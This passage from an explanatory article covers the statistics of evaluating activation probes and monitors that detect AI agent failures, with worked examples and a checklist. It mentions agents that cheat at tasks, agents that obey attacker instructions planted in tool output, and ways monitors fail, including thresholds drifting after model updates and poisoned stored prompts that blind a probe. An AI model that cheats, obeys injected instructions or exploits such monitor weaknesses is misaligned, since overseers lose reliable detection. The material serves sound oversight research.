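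Lu and colleagues checked for simpler explanations in small models trained on artificial commands, where they had the complete training data. Interference was more strongly related to errors than word frequency or co-occurrence was in 11 of 13 settings, and the relation generally held among commands with the same number of concepts. They also trained 75 models on identical data with different random seeds and ranked all 75 sets of interference scores, from worst to best, by how well they predicted a given model's errors. The model's own scores ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. Most of the predictive information was therefore common to all models trained on that data.

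For the language models, the study has no baseline that predicts failure from the question text, so we don't know how much the internal measure improves on one. The study also did not test whether reducing the overlap reduces errors, so the causal explanation is unconfirmed. Still, this is one of the few internal measures that predict errors on inputs the model has not yet seen.

The researcher can look for interference in her probe by measuring the cosine between its weights and the directions for other concepts common in agent runs, such as error messages. She can then remove the overlapping direction from the stored activations and score the runs again. If the false alarms disappear and the correct detections remain, interference was the problem.

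### The order of the tests

The tests on stored activations should come first because they need no new agent runs. Testing the effect of removing a direction means running the agent again. Detecting a fall in the cheating rate from 30 to 20 per cent with 80 per cent probability would take about 290 runs with the direction and 290 without it, plus more for the random controls.

1. **Compare runs with the same wording.** A readout that responds to a word or a project will distort every later test.
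2. **Train a linear probe on raw activations from some of the runs, and test it on the rest.** If it predicts cheating and the SAE features do not, retrain the SAE on agent logs with at least two random seeds, or simply use the probe.
3. **If the linear probe fails too, test new combinations and overlapping directions.** A small neural network that succeeds here shows that the information is present but not linearly readable. If it also fails, try other layers and tokens before running the agent again.
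4. **Remove the direction while the agent works.** If cheating does not change, check for compensation before deciding that the agent does not use the information.
5. **If cheating does change, compare the effect across kinds of project.** An average close to zero can also conceal large effects in opposite directions, so this comparison is worth making even when the overall rate stays the same.

The investigator should not stop at the first positive result, since a readout can have several of these faults at once. She should also set aside some runs that she uses in none of the five steps, because when she tries this many repairs, one may seem to work by chance.

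## Computing and reporting the result

Once the researcher has chosen a readout, she can score the runs she set aside. Whether the result looks good depends heavily on how she calculates it. The study below is invented, with round numbers to make each step easy to check.

### From steps to runs

An agent makes 1,000 runs of 200 steps each and fails in 50 of them. A probe scores every step and flags a run if any score passes the threshold. It flags 45 of the 50 failing runs, or 90 per cent. In the other 950 runs, it raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of steps.

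A good run escapes only if all 200 of its steps do. If false alarms on different steps are independent, the share of good runs that the probe flags is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 601 | 349 | 950 |
| All runs | 646 | 354 | 1,000 |

About 7 per cent of the flagged runs are failures. Choosing runs at random would give 5 per cent, so the probe is almost no help in deciding which runs to read.

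For only 1 per cent of good runs to be flagged, the false-alarm rate per step, $p$, must satisfy $1-(1-p)^{200} = 0.01$. So $p$ must be about 0.005 per cent, or one false alarm in 20,000 steps, which is a hundredth of the previous rate. The stricter threshold this requires will miss more failures. If it still caught 30 of the 50 failures, about three-quarters of the flagged runs would be failures.

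Steps in a real run are rarely independent. An agent that opens a file about cheating may set off the probe for as long as the file stays in its context. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without an assumption about dependence, the false-alarm rate for a run of $n$ steps can be anywhere between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 1. In the invented study, that range is 0.5 to 100 per cent. The rate is lowest if all the false alarms fall in a few runs that set off the probe at every step, and highest if every good run has exactly one false alarm. If false alarms came in bursts of ten steps, the probe would flag about 10 per cent of good runs, and a third of all flagged runs would be failures.

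The researcher can't work out the rate per run from the rate per step, so they should count flagged runs directly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines false alarms per run, as safe outputs in which any step crosses the threshold.

She can then calculate how many alarms would be correct at a different failure rate. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $t$ the share of failing runs that the probe flags and $f$ the share of good runs that it flags, the share of correct alarms (the precision) is

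$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a test set where 87 per cent of runs fail, and warns that most alarms would be false at realistic failure rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read an agent's tool calls rather than its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be correct. That share was 11.7 per cent when the harmless sessions in the test were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were deliberately difficult.

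### Setting the threshold in advance

If the researcher chooses the threshold that looks best on her test runs, its false-alarm rate will probably be higher on new runs. She should set it on separate runs, and she needs enough of them. Suppose she uses the highest score among $m$ good runs and wants to flag at most 1 per cent of future good runs. Her threshold will be too low if none of the $m$ scores falls in the top 1 per cent of all possible scores for good runs, which happens with probability $0.99^m$. She needs at least 299 good runs to keep that probability below 5 per cent.

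By the same calculation, a 5 per cent limit requires 59 runs. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent cases, so no threshold qualified and the probe never raised an alarm. Gao did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

Even with enough cases, the limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Another of Gao's tests involved predicting whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms gave 19 to 20 per cent on the test cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5 per cent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen despite a high AUROC because that threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases.

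Updating a model can make a probe's old threshold wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts so that they flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then applied the probes unchanged to newer versions of each model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

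Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixed the problem without new labels, but attackers could exploit this method by getting harmful prompts into the stored set. If ten of 1,000 stored prompts are harmful and score very high, they fill the top 1 per cent and push the threshold above almost all other scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

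### Uplift and its margin of error

The second part of the invented study uses the uplift design described earlier. The researcher takes another 1,000 runs, half of which fail, and has a language model predict each outcome twice, with and without the readout. The model is right 700 times without the readout and 735 times with it. Adding the readout changes 95 predictions from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points.

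The margin of error depends on how many predictions changed. With $b$ corrected and $c$ spoiled out of $n$, the gain and its standard error are

$$\hat U = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 1.24 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from 1.1 to 5.9 points.

This calculation compares the two predictions for each run, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. If the researcher instead treated 70.0 and 73.5 per cent as results from two unrelated sets of runs, her interval would extend from −0.4 to 7.4 percentage points and include zero. Pairing narrows the interval because some runs are harder to predict than others, and that variation cancels out when both predictions concern the same run.

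With only 100 predictions in the same proportions, the interval would run from −4.2 to 11.2 points, so the study could not tell whether the readout helped or did harm. Miller's formula for planning a study shows how many predictions she needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain she wants to detect with 80 per cent probability, and $s^2$ is the variance of the change in score on a single prediction, about 0.154 in this study. For a gain of 3.5 points, $n$ is about 985. If she measures uplift in AUROC instead of accuracy, she can get an interval by bootstrapping. To do this, she draws runs at random with replacement, recalculates the difference each time and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results.

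### Grouping predictions about the same model

These intervals assume that the 1,000 predictions are independent. They would not be if the runs came from 50 fine-tuned versions of the agent, with 20 runs from each. If the readout happened to reveal when one version cheats, it would improve many of the predictions about that version at once. The problem is extreme in *Pando*, where all 90 predictions about a model depend on a single guess at its rule.

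If each version has $m$ runs, and the gains on two runs of the same version have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 runs per version, a correlation of just 0.1 among runs of the same version makes the standard error 1.7 times as large. The interval then runs from −0.6 to 7.6 points, which includes zero, so the study no longer shows that the readout helps. In real data, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

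Doubling the runs to 40 per version would narrow the margin only from 4.1 points to 3.8, while doubling the number of versions would narrow it to 2.9. When bootstrapping, the researcher should resample whole versions rather than single runs. If all her runs came from one version, her interval would describe only that version, however many runs she had.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a test is meant to rule out. For a probe, this is often that it does no better than guessing, which is easy to reject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for harder comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places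 without correcting for the number of tests.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control for probes. The paper describes probes trained on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. But probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that no layer of the trained model was clearly better. The words of a review reveal a lot about its tone, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers.

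Some probes still did better on trained models than on random networks. Probes for parts of speech did so in BERT's middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small model, a probe could predict the locations of places fairly well from the word vectors that enter the first layer. Passing those vectors through random layers made the prediction worse, and by the final layers the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the random versions.

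The test needs little calculation. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value, which limits how often chance alone would produce such a result, is

$$\frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

At least twenty random networks are needed to get a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and twenty can give a value as low as 0.048. Different comparisons rule out different explanations, so the researcher has to choose a comparison that fits her claim. The last row of the table below shows a comparison adapted to uplift.

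| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe fits chance patterns |
| Random weights | The information comes from the text, whatever the model has learned |
| Partly trained model | The pattern appears early and is not specific to the finished model |
| Readouts from the wrong runs | The predictor does better with any extra material |

A fair comparison also has to control for differences such as size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined circuits, the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and measured how often two reasonable analyses disagreed about them. The analyses disagreed in 73 per cent of pairs for real circuits and 68 per cent for random ones, which made the real circuits seem less stable. When the circuits were the same size, the figures were 27 per cent for real circuits and 42 per cent for random ones.

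The weakness that Karvonen and colleagues saw in labelling scores for sparse autoencoders on Pythia-1B also appears in larger models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, scores were similar for trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and for versions with random weights. However, the features from random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens.

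*The Dead Salmons* concludes that researchers should treat interpretability findings as statistical estimates. A probe's direction or a list of important features comes from a limited sample of texts and would change somewhat with another sample or random seed, so it needs a margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report margins of error for circuits.

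Testing more examples cannot always decide between two explanations of a network's behaviour. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Disabling either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so the other appears to explain the behaviour completely. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units matter. Until someone runs this test, the report should say that either explanation fits.

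### Selecting features and holding out failure types

A researcher who searches a large dictionary for the feature that best predicts failure may find one that looks predictive only by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to failure. With 50 failing and 950 good runs, each feature's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the features vary independently, the best one will reach about 0.67 by chance, but only about 0.5 on new runs.

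A researcher should choose both the layer and the feature before seeing the test runs. Gao also fixed the prompts and the method for combining token scores in advance, and used the test data only once. Shire and Kim report all 137 of their planned analyses, including the predictions that failed, so readers can see how many attempts each success took.

With more than two types of failure, an evaluator can leave each one out of the training data in turn, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does with five types of error. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, a text classifier detected hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.996 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, but 0.520 when trained on a different benchmark. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly all the hijacked runs of the first benchmark and in none of the harmless ones, so the classifier had probably learned the phrases rather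 than how a hijacked agent behaves.

Held-out tests can change which detector scores best. A neural network that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.936 when all the tools were known and 0.674 when their names were hidden. A simpler detector that did not use the names scored 0.830 both times.

Evaluations should report results for each failure type separately, because an average can hide a type that the probe almost always misses. A probe that catches 95 per cent of a common failure and 10 per cent of one a quarter as common will catch 78 per cent of the two combined.

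### Wording a null result

"The readout does not help" is a stronger claim than "we found no uplift". To support the stronger claim, a researcher first has to set a threshold below which an uplift would be too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says she should set it before seeing the data and base it on practical considerations, such as the cost of running the tool. She can then test whether the data rule out an uplift above the threshold.

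Suppose a researcher sets the limit at 3 points, and a second hypothetical tool corrects 70 of 1,000 predictions and spoils 72. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that a 90 per cent interval is conventional because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. Here the interval runs from −2.2 to 1.8 points, entirely inside the limit, so she can report that the study excluded an uplift of 3 points or more. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, the interval would run from −6.4 to 6.0 points, and she should report that she found no uplift but could have missed one of up to 6 points.

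A researcher who set no limit beforehand can still report the largest uplift compatible with the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and treats very wide ones as inconclusive.

Grouping also affects null results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* ruled out effects larger than 0.4 standard deviations in one test, but also reports that the 195 measurements came from 75 prompts. The smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.335 standard deviations if all the measurements were independent, but would be about 0.54, above the 0.4 limit, if repeated measurements of the same prompt added no information.

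A gain can also be real but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to reliably distinguish even a trivial effect from chance.

A fair report of the main invented study would state that the readout raised accuracy by 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 7.6 after grouping by version. This result does not establish that the readout improves accuracy on new versions of the agent, but it does not rule out a useful improvement either. If steps are independent, the probe flags 63 per cent of good runs at its present threshold, which makes it unusable as an alarm.

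### A checklist for published claims

Several of these questions come from the eight items that Gao thinks researchers should specify for any monitor.

1. What behaviour does the claim concern, and did the researchers record it without using the readout?
2. Does the score arrive before the behaviour, and early enough to act on?
3. Did the baseline have all the information available without the model's activations at that moment, and was it a strong predictor?
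4. Is the false-alarm rate per step or per run, and what share of alarms would be correct at a realistic failure rate?
5. Did the researchers fix the threshold, layer and features before the test, and how many alternatives did they try?
6. Does the gain have an interval based on paired predictions and grouped by model or task?
7. What does the same method find in a network with random weights?
8. Did the test include a type of failure that was absent from the training data?
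9. If the result is null, how large an uplift could the study have missed?
10. What does the monitor cost to run, including the time people spend reviewing its alarms?
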